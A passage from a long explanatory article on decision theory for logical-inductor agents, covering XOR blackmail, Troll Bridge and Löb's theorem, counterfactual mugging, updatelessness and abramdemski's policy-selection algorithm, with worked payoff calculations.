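Suppose disasters happen in one round in 10,000, ε is 1%, and the agent would pay in most rounds. It then gets a letter in most rounds and nearly always pays when it gets one, because it can receive a letter and refuse only if there is a disaster. The inductor becomes more than 99% sure that an agent holding a letter will pay. P-chicken then makes the agent refuse, and the blackmailer, foreseeing this, sends a letter only if there is a disaster. So the agent can't go on paying in most rounds.

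The following estimate of how often it does pay is original. Let f be the proportion of rounds in which the agent would pay on receiving a letter, and d the disaster rate. Disasters are unpredictable to the agent, so the two kinds of letter arrive in these proportions of all rounds:

- letters that the agent pays: f × (1 − d)
- letters that it refuses: (1 − f) × d.

The inductor learns how often the agent pays when it has a letter, and p-chicken keeps that frequency from staying above 1 − ε. Refusals must therefore make up at least a fraction ε of the letters:

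(1 − f) × d / [f × (1 − d) + (1 − f) × d] ≥ ε.

When d is much smaller than ε, this simplifies to roughly

f ≤ d/ε.

In the example, the bound is 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. If a payment costs 1 and a disaster costs 2, the agent loses about 0.01 a round, compared with about 1 for an agent that always pays and 0.0002 for one that always refuses.

This is nearly the right behaviour, but the agent does it for a bad reason. In about 99% of rounds the copy would refuse to pay because it was too sure that it would pay. The inductor's confidence is accurate for letters that really arrive, since the agent pays in response to about 99% of them. It is wrong for copies that see a letter when no real one follows, but their refusals never enter the agent's record of real letters.

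The good result is also fragile, because exploring less could make the agent easier to blackmail. To waste less on exploration, a designer might reduce ε from 1% to 0.01%, the same as the disaster rate. The approximation no longer holds at that point, but the full inequality allows the agent to pay in up to half of all rounds.

### A troll that blows up the bridge

Troll Bridge has a more hostile environment. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. In the *Musings on Exploration* version, crossing safely is worth 1 and staying put is worth 0.5. If the agent crosses because its exploration rule was active, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

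LICDT judges crossing by E_n(U_n | A_n = cross and S_n), which covers only exploratory crossings, and every one of those ends in an explosion. Its estimates approach 0 for crossing and 0.5 for staying. However optimistic it was at the start, it ends up crossing only when forced to. If ε is 1% and exploration divides evenly between the two actions, it averages

0.995 × 0.5 = 0.4975.

LIEDT estimates the value of crossing from all its crossings, both deliberate and exploratory. We assume for now that it is a simple learner that estimates payoffs from its record and doesn't reason about its own code. If a fraction c of its crossings are deliberate, crossing is worth c on average, so it crosses when c is above one half. If it starts out expecting an explosion, it crosses only when it explores, so c is 0 and every crossing confirms its expectation. An agent that starts out expecting success crosses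 deliberately in 99% of rounds and by exploration in another 0.5%, so c is about 0.995 and it keeps crossing. It averages 0.9925, about twice as much as LICDT.

Conditioning on crossing without exploring would not solve the problem for LIEDT, even though those crossings always yield a utility of 1. A cautious agent never crosses without exploring, so the condition would have a probability near zero. The agent would then have no evidence about what follows from it, which is the difficulty that exploration was supposed to remove.

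### Löb's theorem and the agent that stops crossing

An agent that can reason about its own code appears to do worse than the simple learner. According to an argument due mainly to Sam Eisenstat, the agent will eventually refuse to cross, even if it started with good beliefs and has crossed safely many times. The argument relies on Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

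Write □φ for "Peano arithmetic proves φ". One might expect Peano arithmetic to prove

□φ → φ

for every sentence φ, since this only expresses confidence that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out for any φ that it can't prove outright: if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. Take φ to be 0 = 1. The statement □φ → φ then amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and if Peano arithmetic proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So Gödel's result that such a system can't prove its own consistency, unless it is inconsistent, is a special case.

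The theorem also means that to prove φ, it is enough to prove that if φ is provable, then φ is true. For Troll Bridge, let L_n be the sentence "if the agent crosses in round n, its payoff is 0". For large n, the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose the agent has a proof of L_n by the time it decides.
2. Its inductor gives proved sentences probabilities close to 1, so it expects a payoff close to 0 if it crosses. Exploration keeps the probability of crossing high enough for this expectation to be reliable.
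3. Staying is worth 0.5, so the agent won't cross by choice.
4. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring. The troll then blows up the bridge and the payoff is 0, which makes L_n true.
5. So if there is a proof of L_n, then L_n is true. The agent's deductive process can prove this too, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove L_n.

None of these steps depends on what the agent has experienced. *Troll Bridge*, a longer treatment of the problem, describes an inductor-based agent that crosses for a long time and reliably collects the full payoff, then finds the proof and stops crossing. From then on it crosses only when exploring, so L_n is true in every later round and the agent never sees anything that contradicts its proof.

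The result for inductors has only a proof sketch. abramdemski, who published it and credits the ideas mainly to Eisenstat, was fairly sure of the conclusion but had not checked the sketch in detail. *Troll Bridge* repeats the result but omits the proof for inductors. One reader objected that Löb's theorem is about everything a system can prove, while a real agent can find only finitely many proofs. The reply was that Andrew Critch has proved a version for bounded proof searches, but applying it takes further assumptions because a bounded search might not find the right proof.

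### Where the argument came from

Eisenstat's argument is more secure for the older, proof-searching agents. In their version of the problem, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. A safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion −10 and staying 0. The agent takes the action with the best payoff it can prove, and stays if it proves nothing useful.

Suppose this agent has a proof that crossing yields −10, and crosses anyway. According to its code, it must also have proved that crossing yields something better. The two proofs together imply that it doesn't cross. But it did cross, and Peano arithmetic can verify that by following the agent's computation, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and it stays. (As a reader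 of *Troll Bridge* noticed, the post applies the theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. Making that assumption second, as here, avoids the problem.)

Staying is a reasonable decision for such an agent, because it acts only on what it can prove and it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But its certainty that crossing would lead to an explosion seems wrong, because walking onto a bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent.

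An agent that uses probabilities should be able to cross as a calculated risk, so its failure to cross is harder to justify. *Troll Bridge* also considers an agent that assigns probability zero to anything its logic refutes, and crosses if it ever assigns probability zero to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses for that reason. By the same argument, the agent stays almost regardless of the stakes. Even if a safe crossing were worth 10 and an explosion −0.000001, it would stay, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed.

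*Troll Bridge* compares this to the smoking lesion. Inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would make the agent more likely to cross and also cause the explosion. An evidential agent that gives up smoking treats a symptom of the lesion as though it caused cancer. The agent at the bridge similarly treats crossing, a symptom of inconsistency, as though it caused the explosion.

### Is the agent's reasoning circular?

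One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent would cross only after proving that crossing was a good idea, and such a proof would mean that its logic was inconsistent, then it is right to expect an explosion if it crosses. Another pointed out that an observer who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross would also expect an explosion, but thought that the agent, when choosing, should consider only what its crossing would cause.

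The reply defending the problem used a chess analogy. Suppose a player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the attack. The player concludes that the sacrifice is a mistake, and so rejects a winning move because making it would suggest that they are a poor player.

Under questioning, the defender withdrew part of this claim. If there is independent evidence that a move is foolish, then making it is some evidence that the player is having a bad day and should expect to play the next few moves badly. The reasoning is faulty only when it is circular, so that the move looks foolish because later moves would go wrong, and later moves would go wrong because the move looks foolish.

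The defender could accept that the proof-searching agent might not be reasoning in a circle, because its inability to prove the bridge safe is an independent reason for caution. The agent that uses probabilities has no such reason to be certain of disaster, and neither does an inductor-based agent that has already crossed a thousand times. Its only new evidence against crossing is a proof that works because the agent will accept it.

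### Ways across the bridge

The argument for inductors works only if a proof of L_n settles what the agent believes. A commenter on abramdemski's sketch doubted this and suggested considering a trader that holds 90% of the money and keeps betting that crossing is good. The reply was that a proof against crossing would bankrupt this trader at once if the inductor gave every proved sentence probability 1, but might not if the inductor raised the probabilities of proved sentences more gradually.

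*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), a follow-up by the forum writer Diffractor, found that even the standard inductor has a loophole that lets the argument succeed. Each trader's budget limits how much it could lose in any world the deductive process hasn't ruled out. Once the process has proved a sentence, no trader can lose money by buying it, so the budget no longer limits how much they buy. A trader with hardly any money can then buy an enormous number of shares and overwhelm the rich trader.

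The loophole also affects the 5 and 10 problem. If the deductive process proves that taking the 10 yields 10, a small trader can overwhelm the rich trader that was making the agent take the 5. Diffractor concludes that the usual argument that the agent takes the 5 is invalid as it stands, but strongly suspects that a suitable order of proofs could still lead the agent to either choice.

Diffractor gets the agent across the bridge by changing the budget rule so that a trader's wealth also limits how many shares it can trade at once. One trader, the "enforcer", starts with a fortune and buys contracts on a successful crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. As long as its money lasts, the expected payoff of crossing stays at or above 0.505, more than staying is worth, so the agent crosses. Traders who bet against the enforcer lose on average, because they sell for at most 51 cents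 a contract that pays a dollar on almost every crossing. A proof of L_n would no longer force the agent to believe L_n, so the second step of the argument fails and the proof need never appear.

This solution relies on a result about gamblers with unequal bankrolls that Diffractor expects to be true but did not prove. It also assumes that the deductive process does not report explosions sooner than safe crossings. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it by placing rapidly growing bets on settled sentences. Diffractor argues that the market keeps all the good properties proved in the original paper, but calls the design "horribly hacky" and expects the true solution to work without exploration.

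*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* objects more generally to loosening the link between proof and belief, because a market that is slow to believe proved sentences lets anyone make a riskless profit by betting on them. Tightening the link is an improvement by the usual standards for beliefs, but here it makes the agent stop crossing, and nobody has a principled reason to make an exception for this case.

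The post's own proposal is to calculate a counterfactual expectation separately from the conditional one, which is meant to let the agent cross without loosening that link. Such an agent could find a proof of L_n and still cross, because it would still expect crossing to go well. A proof of L_n would then not make L_n true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the proof doesn't exist. Without that proof, the conditional expectation of crossing also stays high, so a bookmaker has no gap between the two expectations to exploit. However, the post doesn't develop this proposal into a detailed theory.

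A reader of *Troll Bridge* suggested a simpler solution, that the agent should notice this line of thought is dangerous and stop thinking. But the proof is short, so an agent that stopped early enough to miss it would be acting on beliefs that were still poor. The agent also could not find out whether it had wrongly judged a useful line of thought to be dangerous.

### Is it fair to punish exploration?

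*Musings on Exploration* dismisses Troll Bridge as an unfair argument against exploration, though it also opposes exploration rules. It argues that a troll can be designed to defeat almost any method of learning by trial. If an agent sometimes acts at random, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever it does. If the agent overrates untried actions and occasionally tries neglected ones, the troll can target those occasions, and an agent that initially underrated crossing will settle on not crossing. If the agent adds a bonus for what it expects to learn, the troll can blow up the bridge when the bonus for crossing is above some threshold. A troll could even target people, by blowing up the bridge whenever someone thinks, "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens".

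Randomised trials are one of the best ways to learn what causes what, and the troll punishes the agent for running them. The post concludes that nobody should demand good performance in an environment that undermines the agent's ability to learn about it.

It allowed one possible exception, Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it finds each one, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. A commenter objected that this is still randomisation, so a troll can target it. The author replied that Troll Bridge needs two separate reasons for crossing, while Thompson sampling has only one rule for choosing. But the author conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses without ranking crossing highest, which mostly removes the exception.

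*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* accepts that some versions of the problem are unfair and offers two tests for when it reveals a real fault in the agent. The first is whether the agent fails regardless of its starting beliefs. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, doesn't, because it will keep crossing if it starts out confident. Its failure when it starts out cautious is unfortunate but not irrational.

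A troll could make failure certain by also blowing up the bridge under anyone who crosses without a record of safe crossings. It would then punish cautious agents for exploring and confident agents for having no evidence, so no agent could build up the record. The second test excludes this version because it requires that the agent still have a way out that it fails to take, and here the agent has none. If every crossing fails, the agent is right to stop crossing.

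Eisenstat's version is meant to pass both tests. If his argument is correct, the agent ends up refusing to cross, whatever it believed at first, even though it could cross safely.

The simple form of Troll Bridge is therefore unfair by abramdemski's own definition, which excludes any environment whose payoffs depend on why the agent acted. LICDT's failure there shows, unsurprisingly, that exploration is a poor guide when the environment treats explorers differently. But the agents in *Musings on Exploration* start with a low estimate of the value of crossing and never get good evidence. Those examples don't excuse an agent that has good evidence and abandons it because of a proof. An unfair environment can still expose bad reasoning, and Troll Bridge does so if the sketch for inductors holds up.

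### Would an agent remove its own exploration rule?

*Musings on Exploration* predicts that a capable agent would delete its exploration rule. The agent maximises its expected payoff except when the rule makes it do something else, so it expects to do better without the rule. AIXI, for example, expects a higher payoff from its ordinary policy than from the same policy with forced exploration added.

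The commenter who doubted this prediction pointed to the chicken rule, without which it is unclear how a proof-searching agent could decide at all. The commenter thought similar reasons applied to the inductor's exploration rules, although these do the agent more harm in practice.

The commenter compared this choice to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. How an agent would act on seeing a full box determines whether it sees one. Similarly, how it would act on finding a proof of its own action affects how well it can reason when it finds no such proof. An agent that understood this might keep the chicken rule in general and suspend it at the troll's bridge.

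*Troll Bridge* describes the dilemma as a catch-22. The chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs but gives the troll something to target. Spurious proofs are much more common than trolls, so deleting the rule would do more harm than good.

It is harder to know what an agent built on an inductor would decide. Most of what researchers understand about agents that judge or rewrite their own code comes from purely logical settings, where Löb's theorem largely determines the results. But Eisenstat has pointed out that the theorem fails if "provable" is replaced by "has a probability of at least 0.95". The commenter therefore thought that an agent's reasons for keeping or removing exploration could be quite different from those that apply to the chicken rule.

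## Counterfactual mugging when the agent already knows the coin

In Newcomb's problem, LIEDT and LICDT take one box as long as the predictor can foresee their exploration. Such a predictor doesn't help them in counterfactual mugging, where the prize depends on what the agent would do if a fact it already knows were different. Garrabrant wrote a version of this problem for agents built on inductors and presented it as the second major obstacle to a decision theory for such agents, after the lack of evidence about actions the agent never takes.

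### A mugging with two inductors

In each round n the agent takes a 5 or a 10, as before. There is also a bit b_n, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit when it acts, and the predictor doesn't. The payoff is

U_n = (A_n + b_n × 100 × Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

The predictor uses a second logical inductor, Q_n. Its forecast, q_n = Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0), is the probability it assigns to the agent taking the 5 if the bit b_n is 0. The second term of the payoff, which depends on q_n, adds at most 0.1 when b_n is 1 and nothing when b_n is 0.

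A bit of 0 corresponds to tails in Nesov's story. When the bit is 0, taking the 5 is like handing over the $100, and the agent loses 0.005 by doing so. A bit of 1 corresponds to heads, where the predictor awards a prize of 0.1 if it forecasts that the agent would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. The prize is 20 times the loss here and 100 times the loss in Nesov's version. The agent also chooses between the 5 and the 10 when the bit is 1, but that choice doesn't affect the prize.

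The bits b_n are sentences that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove, and fair coin tosses determine whether they are true. The agent's deductive process reports b_n by step n. Since no program can compute random bits, Garrabrant changes the definition of a logical inductor slightly to let the deductive process and the traders look them up. The predictor receives the bits much later, and at step n it knows b_i only if f(i) < n, where f is some fast-growing function. If f(i) is 2^i, then at step 1,000 the agent knows a thousand bits and the predictor knows nine. In every other respect the predictor is far more powerful. It also knows exactly what the agent would do if the deductive process reported a false value of the bit.

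The bit represents a calculation that the agent has finished and the predictor hasn't run. An actual calculation, such as the parity of a digit of π, would be a problem because such a powerful predictor would normally have done it too. Suppose the prize is available when the digit is odd, and the predictor has worked out that it is odd. Its forecast of what the agent would do with an even digit then depends on a condition it knows is false. By the convention for impossible conditions, that forecast would equal 1, so every agent would win the prize. The forecast has a clear meaning only if the predictor still considers both values possible.

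### Why the agent always takes the 10

If the bit is 0, the agent cannot win the prize and its payoff is A_n/1000, which is 0.010 when A_n = 10 and 0.005 when A_n = 5.

If the bit is 1, the payoff is (A_n + 100 × q_n)/1000. Here q_n is the forecast of what the agent would do on learning that the bit was 0, and nothing the agent does now affects it. Choosing 10 therefore yields a payoff 0.005 higher than choosing 5, whatever q_n is.

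LIEDT and LICDT both learn these comparisons and take the 10 in either case. The predictor foresees this, so q_n is close to 0 and the agent almost never gets the prize. Leaving exploration aside, the four possible policies have these payoffs:

| Action if the bit is 0 | Action if the bit is 1 | Payoff at 0 | Payoff at 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
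| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The best policy takes the 5 at 0 and the 10 at 1. It gives up 0.005 in half the rounds to gain 0.1 in the other half, and earns almost six times as much as the agents.

### Why exploration and better prediction don't help

Garrabrant made Q_n powerful enough to predict every exploratory action, which removes the difficulty the agent had with an equally powerful predictor in Newcomb's problem. But the agent still can't observe the benefit of taking the 5 at 0. If it takes the 5 at 0 while exploring, it gets 0.005 because that round has no prize, and the prize doesn't depend on whether it takes the 5 at 1.

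More exploration does raise the average payoff, but only by accident. If exploration divides evenly between the two actions, a copy of the agent that learns the bit is 0 takes the 5 in a fraction ε/2 of rounds. The average payoff is then

0.010 + 0.0225 × ε,

or about 0.0102 when ε is 1%. An agent that explored in every round, and so acted at random, would average 0.0325, more than three times as much as one that chose carefully. But the agent would draw no lesson from this. At a bit of 1 it would see the prize turn up in some rounds and not in others, with no connection to what it had just done.

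That last point assumes that exploring at 1 is not evidence that the copy would explore at 0. Garrabrant's post doesn't discuss this assumption, but the two cases involve different prices for the exploration sentence S_n, so there is no obvious reason for them to match. If they did match, LICDT would do even worse, because its exploratory 5s at 1 would coincide with the copy's 5s at 0 and earn 0.105. It would then learn to take the 5 at 1 while still taking the 10 at 0, which is the worst policy in the table.

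A more accurate predictor doesn't help either, since it would correctly predict that this agent takes the 10. Better knowledge of what its actions would lead to wouldn't be enough. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, a forum post replying to Garrabrant's, supposes that the first obstacle has been overcome and that the agent has a trustworthy account of what each alternative would have earned. The agent would still see no gain in paying Omega, because paying can't make an even digit odd.

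### An agent that hasn't learned the bit yet

Now suppose the agent has to act before it learns b_n. It gives each value a probability of 1/2 and must do the same thing in both cases. The predictor foresees the action, including any exploration, so q_n is 1 if the agent takes the 5 and 0 if it takes the 10. The expected payoffs are

- the 5: (5 + 0.5 × 100) / 1000 = 0.055
- the 10: 10 / 1000 = 0.010.

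Exploration now teaches the right lesson, and both agents take the 5. (Garrabrant's post says that the agent would converge to the 10 here, but this contradicts the payoffs it gives.)

The agent averages 0.055 when it doesn't know the bit and 0.010 when it does, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.045 a round to stop its deductive process from reporting the bit. An agent that followed the best policy in the table would benefit from knowing the bit. It would take the 10 when the bit is 1 and average 0.0575, slightly more than an agent that doesn't know the bit can.

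Partial information about the bit is much less harmful to the agent than knowing the bit. Suppose the agent has a clue about the bit, and the predictor considers what the agent would do with the same clue. Let β be the agent's probability that the bit is 1, in which case there is a prize to win. The 5 is worth 0.005 + 0.1 × β and the 10 is worth 0.010, so the agent takes the 5 as long as β is above 5%.

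Learning that the bit is 1 hurts the agent in a different way. The prize is now certain to be available, but the predictor is forecasting the action of an agent that has learned that the bit is 0. The agent's own action is no longer the one being forecast, so it loses its influence over the prize.

### How a logical coin becomes known too early

When the coin is a mathematical fact, the agent can't simply avoid learning the result, because the computation that improves its other beliefs may also reveal it.

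The agent can come to know the coin through a proof. If Omega uses the parity of the 10,000th digit of π in every round, a proof of that parity has some fixed length. Once the deductive process reaches that length, the agent knows the coin in every later round. Making the coin harder each round may not prevent this. Suppose the coin in round n is the parity of digit number n². A deductive process that lists theorems with proofs of at most n characters won't have reached this digit by day n. But a trader can calculate the digit in polynomial time and bet on it, so the price is already close to 0 or 1.

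Traders can also find patterns without doing the whole calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems φ_n, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. A fast rule that picked out the rounds with even digits would therefore reveal the coin long before any proof did. The probability for a coin based on digit Ack(n, n) stays near 50% only if no such rule exists.

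Other coins become known gradually. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a 2018 forum post, considers a coin that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Many quick tests give partial evidence about this. For example, if the digits add up to a multiple of 3, the number isn't prime. The post finds no clear line between the tests the agent should use and those it should ignore.

The agent might try to rely on coins it knows are hard to determine. A commenter on the post examined this idea using agents that search for proofs. The agent can find short proofs, the predictor can find medium ones, and only a long proof can determine the coin's outcome. The agent tries to prove what each action would earn on heads and on tails, adds the two amounts, and takes the action with the highest total it can prove. The predictor pays $10,000 on heads if it can prove that the agent would pay $100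 on tails.

1. The agent finds a short proof that paying has a total of $10,000 − $100 = $9,900.
2. Refusing could have a better total only if the predictor proved that the agent would pay on tails even though the agent refuses.
3. But the predictor can simulate the agent, so it can also prove that the agent refuses. Together these proofs would imply that the coin isn't tails.
4. That would be a medium-length proof of how the coin landed, and by assumption there isn't one. The agent therefore finds nothing better than $9,900, and pays.

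The commenter did not regard this as a success, because the agent doesn't know that the coin is hard to predict. To work out what refusing would earn, it would have to rule out a medium-length proof about the coin, and short proofs can't do that. It pays only because it can't finish comparing paying with refusing. The commenter expected logical inductors to have the same difficulty. The post's author disagreed, arguing that an inductor could learn from experience, or from the assumptions behind cryptography, that a certain kind of coin is hard to predict. The commenter accepted that this might be right. But to choose a policy while the coin is still unknown, the inductor has to choose early, when its other beliefs may still be poor.

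In Nesov's story, the agent can also learn the coin's outcome by observation. If Omega asks for the money only when the digit is even, the request reveals the parity, even to an agent that could never have calculated it.

### No prior to go back to

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a simple solution. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every way the world might be, and learning a fact means ruling some of these out. The agent can keep the original probabilities and use them to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, it chooses the policy π that maximises

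E(U | the agent's policy is π),

where the expectation uses the prior. In Garrabrant's problem the prior gives each value of the bit a probability of 1/2. The agent compares the four rows of the table, chooses the second, and follows it even after learning that the bit is 0.

An agent that decides from its prior can sometimes still use what it has learned since, depending on which possible observations the predictor considers. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe a mugging with a biased coin, in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. Every bias is equally likely beforehand, and the agent sees some demonstration tosses first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the updateless agent uses them to estimate the bias, and pays if the estimated probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row the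 estimate is 11/12, so it refuses. If Omega instead averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, the agent ignores the tosses and pays.

A logical inductor has no prior of this kind, because its prices don't come from ruling out possibilities in an original distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains why such a prior is hard to construct. No computable probability distribution can agree with all the consequences of a theory as rich as arithmetic. A computable prior over mathematics would therefore contain no fully correct hypothesis, and the agent's beliefs would keep swinging instead of settling as it updated on more theorems.

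The inductor's prices on its first day are a poor substitute for a prior. As Demski and colleagues put it, its early beliefs "can be almost anything". Replacing the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers would still leave a logical inductor, because the criterion allows the limited profit that a trader could make in that time. An agent that chose its policy on day one might therefore pay Omega, refuse or do something absurd. For this reason, abramdemski's proposed policy selection uses an early stage of the inductor but not the first.

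The number of policies is also a problem. Garrabrant's version has one unknown bit and two actions, which makes four policies. If the agent's response could depend on ten bits, there would be 1,024 possible observations and 2^1024 policies. *Embedded Agency* points out that the updateless approach requires the earlier, less capable self to choose among all of these, which makes sense only if that self can foresee every situation. But an agent that is still learning mathematics will later have ideas that its earlier self could not have listed.

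Sam Eisenstat has tried to make an inductor's changes of belief look more like Bayesian updates, using a construction that Demski and colleagues describe, called Bayesian Logical Induction. A sentence that lists all of tomorrow's prices is too long for the inductor to price today, so Eisenstat adds a separate rule for such sentences. Today's price for a sentence φ must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by today's probability for each full list of tomorrow's prices. For example, if the sentence "this digit is even" is priced at 50% today and its price tomorrow will be either 0 or 1, the two prices must be equally likely. The change in prices from one day to the next then counts as an update on learning the new list.

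This gives the agent something to treat as an observation, which updateless decision theory needs. But the rule also allows an inductor to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, in which case it would give any real change probability zero. The construction also doesn't make the earliest beliefs more sensible. A related design, the universal inductor, is a true probability distribution at every stage, but *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* found that it doesn't supply the missing uncertainty about computations.

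*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* replaces the prior with a long sequence of similar problems and has the agent adopt whichever strategy would have earned the most on average. In a sequence of muggings that uses consecutive digits of π, paying earns more on average than refusing, because about half the digits are odd. But if the sequence includes only the rounds with even digits, paying loses $100 every time, although the agent faces the same request in each of those rounds. The best strategy therefore depends on the choice of sequence, as it would on the choice of prior, and the post gives no general method for choosing the sequence.

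### The wish to bind one's later self

Before it learns the bit, an agent that understands its own design can predict that it will take the 10 either way and average 0.010. It would do better to commit to taking the 5 if the bit is 0, and this commitment is worth up to 0.0475 a round. If the bit then turns out to be 0, the agent prefers to escape the commitment because taking the 10 would earn 0.005 more, so its earlier and later selves disagree about what to do even though they have the same payoff function.

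Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability, meaning that the agent would prefer to replace its own decision theory with another. Garrabrant considers this a bad sign for any decision theory, especially when someone is trying to understand what an agent using it will do. Someone might analyse an agent that takes the 10, but the agent could then rewrite itself as one that takes the 5.

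Garrabrant thinks situations like this come up all the time, though the problem may look contrived. Suppose a friend asks whether you know a secret, and you don't. Saying so would be easiest, but if you always say so when you don't know one, refusing to answer at other times will reveal that you do. It may be worth accepting some awkwardness now so that you behave the same way in both cases, which benefits the version of you that has a secret. Poker players face this constantly, because betting differently with weak and strong hands reveals which they hold.

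*Embedded Agency* gives a card game with the same structure as counterfactual mugging. Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own losses give him a reason to state his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If Alice shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the deal, she would therefore want to commit to keeping her card hidden. Once she holds a low card, keeping that commitment costs her 25 cents with no benefit.

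A Bayesian updateless agent doesn't need commitments of this kind. Demski and colleagues prove this for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, assuming that its payoff depends only on its behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour, and so the same payoff, without any rewriting. The agent could have chosen that second policy from the start, so it never strictly prefers to change itself. They find the result unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't make all its decisions in one calculation and has to do some new thinking in each situation. They also conclude that logical induction alone doesn't support a suitable version of the theory.

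An agent built on an inductor would therefore have to make an explicit commitment before it learned the coin's outcome. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued that ordinary expected-utility reasoning already requires this, because an agent offered the chance today to become one that pays Omega tomorrow should accept. The commenter concluded that studying such reflectively inconsistent theories is a waste of time, since an AI wouldn't keep them for long. The post's author replied that it might be impossible to combine full updatelessness with logical induction, and that researchers might have to give up reflective consistency and look for another way to get what they wanted from it.

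## Choosing a policy from an earlier stage of reasoning

In counterfactual mugging, an agent built on a logical inductor may know how the coin landed by the time it acts, but it didn't know at earlier stages of its reasoning. If it uses its beliefs from one of those stages to choose how it will respond to whatever it learns later, it needs no separate commitment. The same method, which began as an attempt to repair exploration, also improves the agent's results in Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail.

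### Exploration that predictors can foresee

LIEDT and LICDT explore at moments that an equal predictor can't foresee, so they learn only what unpredicted one-boxing earns. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that the agent should instead explore at moments that others can foresee. A predictor would then fill the box before the agent explored by one-boxing, and the agent would learn that predictable one-boxing earns 9.

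In the simplest version, the agent explores on a public schedule, say every hundredth round. One problem is that the agent's own inductor would also predict the schedule. In a round where the agent is certain to take one box, the probability that it takes both is almost zero, so its estimate for taking both is unreliable, as in the 5 and 10 problem. The other problem arises in games, where an agent that visibly commits to cooperating in the current round gives its opponent no reason to cooperate, so the agent learns to defect. It also sees only the results of fixed actions, which won't teach it to randomise in a game like matching pennies.

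For games, the post has the agent explore policies instead of actions. A policy can respond to the agent's beliefs as well as its observations. NicerBot, for example, cooperates slightly more often than it expects its opponent to. If the opponent can see that the agent will be NicerBot this round, the opponent gains by cooperating, and the agent learns that NicerBot is a good policy.

This works only against some opponents. LIEDT and LICDT defect anyway, and a shrewder player might deliberately defect until the agent tried an even more generous policy. NicerBot is also not an equilibrium. With the earlier payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 10. If NicerBot adds one percentage point to its forecast, an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time gets full cooperation and earns 10 − 0.99 = 9.01, slightly more than the 9 it would earn by always cooperating.

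The post has an earlier stage of the agent's inductor generate the exploration. The sentence that triggers exploration now refers to its own price at stage m instead of stage n, so the stage-m inductor can't predict the exploration and has reliable conditional expectations. Anyone who runs the inductor past stage m can look up that price and see whether the agent will explore.

Choosing an action at an early stage only means running the inductor for less time and acting on worse beliefs. If the early stage instead chooses a policy, that policy can use the beliefs of a much later stage.

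### The algorithm

abramdemski turns this idea into an algorithm called policy selection. It needs a slowly growing function f, such as log₂ n rounded down, and a finite set of policies Π_n. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's prices at stage n and outputs an action. In round n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor to the early stage m = f(n).
2. For each policy p in Π_n, it calculates E_m(U_x | f(x) = m and policy_x = p), where x is an unspecified round and policy_x is the policy the agent uses in that round.
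3. It sets policy_n to the policy with the highest expectation, unless the exploration rule applies at stage m. In that case it sets policy_n to a pseudorandom member of Π_n.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n and takes the action A_n = policy_n(P_n).

For example, log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9, so in round 1,000,000 the agent chooses its policy at stage 19. The expectation concerns an unspecified round x because the number n may be too long for stage m to have prices for sentences that mention it. Every round from 524,288 to 1,048,575 has f(x) = 19, and the inductor estimates how each policy would do in a round from this range. The policy can still respond to the particular round, because the stage-n prices cover it. (abramdemski assumes an inductor that resists traders with exponential running time, so that it has good beliefs about such sentences early enough.)

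The second step applies LIEDT's evidential rule to policies, and at an earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, LIEDT already knows an equal predictor's forecast when it compares actions. At stage 19 the inductor doesn't yet know the forecast, but it can learn that the box tends to be full in rounds with a one-boxing policy.

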